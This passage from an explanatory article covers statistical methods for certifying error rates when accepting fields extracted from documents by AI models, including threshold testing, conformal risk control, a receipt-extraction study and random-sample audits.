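With 200 accepted fields, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence (δ = 5%), an error rate at the limit would give ten errors on average. The threshold passes with four errors (p = 2.6%) but fails with five (p = 6.2%), even though five errors is an observed error rate of only 2.5%.

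Companies usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most fields. Each additional threshold they test raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. If 20 unsafe thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Results for thresholds tested on the same fields aren't independent, so the real risk is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

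The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each needs a p of at most 0.5%, so a threshold that accepts 200 fields passes only if at most two of them are wrong.

Fixed-sequence testing usually loses less coverage. Before looking at the calibration data, the company puts the thresholds in order, normally from strictest to loosest. It then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure, which lets it use the full 5% at every step. The table gives an invented example.

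| Threshold | Fields accepted | Errors | p | Fixed sequence | Bonferroni, three thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0 | 0.6% | Pass | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2.6% | Pass | Fail |
| 0.85 | 300 | 9 | 6.5% | Fail | Fail |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies 0.90, while Bonferroni certifies only 0.95 and accepts half as many fields. If no threshold passes, every field goes to review.

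In either case, the guarantee has the form

P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where R(λ) is the true error rate among the fields accepted at the chosen threshold λ. It holds for any model and any confidence score. A poor score doesn't make the certificate false, but it may leave few fields to accept or none at all.

### An average limit is easier to meet

A weaker guarantee limits the error rate only on average. The method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) picks the threshold so that the expected loss stays below α. It adds one worst-case loss to those in the calibration set to allow for the next, unseen item.

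The basic method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains how the proof depends on this. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted fields, doesn't meet the requirement. If a threshold accepts 200 fields with four errors, a stricter one might reject 100 correct fields and keep all four errors, which raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that replaces each loss with the largest loss at any stricter threshold. This restores the guarantee but makes the method more cautious.

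For accepted fields, a common version of the rule is

(1 + errors) / (1 + accepted fields) ≤ α

With 200 accepted fields and a 5% limit, this rule allows nine errors, while the certificate allows four. The certificate is stricter because it requires 95% confidence that the error rate is within the limit, whereas this rule only keeps the average error rate within it.

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) compares such guarantees on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts. The model received the receipts' OCR text, not their images, so the study tests acceptance rules but not image reading. Only 49% of the fields were correct. Gurram split the receipts into calibration and test halves in 40 different ways and set an error limit of 10% and, for the certificates, a confidence level of 90%.

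| Type of limit | Fields accepted | Error rate | Splits with more than 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Certificate, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| Certificate, corrected for fields from the same receipt | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Certificate, treating whole receipts as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Under the average rule, the mean error rate was below 10%, as guaranteed. But a company sets its threshold only once, and in nearly half of the splits that threshold would have let through too many errors. The first row uses a stronger confidence score than the others, so the drop from 31.8% to 17.1% isn't due to the guarantee alone. The strictest certificate, which limits the average error rate per receipt, accepted no fields in 47.5% of the splits.

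### Mistakes that invalidate the certificate

The calculation with 200 fields assumes that fields fail independently, but fields from the same document often fail together, for instance because the scan is blurred. Gurram estimated that this roughly halved the information in the calibration set. If 200 fields are worth only 100 independent ones, the 5% limit allows one error in 100 but not two, so an observed error rate of 2% no longer passes.

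Using the same fields to train the classifier and choose the threshold also makes the results look too good. When Gurram did this with a flexible classifier and the average rule, the error rate on new receipts was 12.7% instead of the intended 10%, and it exceeded 10% in 95% of the splits. Setting aside separate receipts for choosing the threshold reduced the error rate to 9.2%.

Scores with few distinct values cause another difficulty, because a threshold has to accept or reject all the fields with the same score. In one run, a fault had removed a useful signal, and the smallest group that any threshold could accept had 245 fields and an error rate of 11.4%, so no threshold could meet the 10% limit. Agreement among five samples and the confidence that models report are both prone to this problem, since agreement has only six possible values and many models output the same few confidence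 numbers.

Even a valid certificate describes the accepted fields as a group. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 fields, 950 typed and 50 handwritten, and misreads 19 of the typed ones and 30 of the handwritten ones. The overall error rate is 4.9%, which meets a 5% limit, but 60% of the accepted handwritten fields are wrong. A company can certify the two groups separately if it has enough labelled examples of each, but it still can't certify an individual field.

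The certificate also applies only to documents like those in the calibration set. A new supplier, a different scanner or an update to the VLM can change the error rate while the threshold stays the same, as VERDICT's results on new forms illustrate. The 95% confidence accounts only for chance in which documents ended up in the calibration set, not for such changes.

### Checking a random sample

The simplest way to estimate an error rate is to pick outputs at random from those the system has accepted, compare each with the image and count the errors. This method needs no confidence signal, and it works as well for an archive a historian transcribed with a chat app as for a bank's invoices.

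If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation is called the rule of three. With no errors in 300 outputs, the limit is about 1%. The table gives limits for other samples, also at 95% confidence.

| Outputs checked | No errors | One error | Two errors |
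|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Small samples can't support claims of very high accuracy. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) reports an extraction accuracy of 1.00 for financial statements and describes a manual check of 20 of them. Even if all 20 were right, up to 14% of the other statements could contain an error. Lonkar calculates that a company would need 2,995 checks without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1%.

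The limit applies to whatever unit the person counts. If a historian checks 300 random words and finds no errors, up to 1% of the words may still be wrong, or three on a 300-word page. The words should come from many different pages, because the error rate on one clear page is a poor guide to the rate on blurred ones. Reading the image before the model's version also helps, since a plausible misreading is easy to accept once seen.

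Gurram had three people check 149 accepted fields without knowing the system's verdict. They found two wrong, an error rate of 1.3% (95% interval 0.2% to 4.8%). Automatic comparison with the reference data had given 9.7% for the same method. Gurram attributes the difference to the automatic comparison being too strict, since 21% of the fields it marked wrong on receipts were actually correct. Correcting for this would lower 9.7% only to about 7.7%, unless such false alarms were much more common among the accepted fields. The audit shows how much a measured error rate can depend on who or what checks the fields.

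A random sample also reveals confident errors that the acceptance rule should have stopped, which a company never sees if it reviews only low-scoring fields. Jin and colleagues note that banks already have to check samples of processed documents, including automatically approved ones, and these checks provide new labels for retraining the classifier and resetting its threshold.

Audits have to continue for as long as the system is in use. Lonkar suggests watching for unfamiliar templates or a fall in image quality, but these signs can only prompt a new sample, because measuring the error rate requires labelled outputs. After a change to the model, the prompt, the image processing or the threshold, the earlier audit no longer describes the system in use, and the count has to start again.
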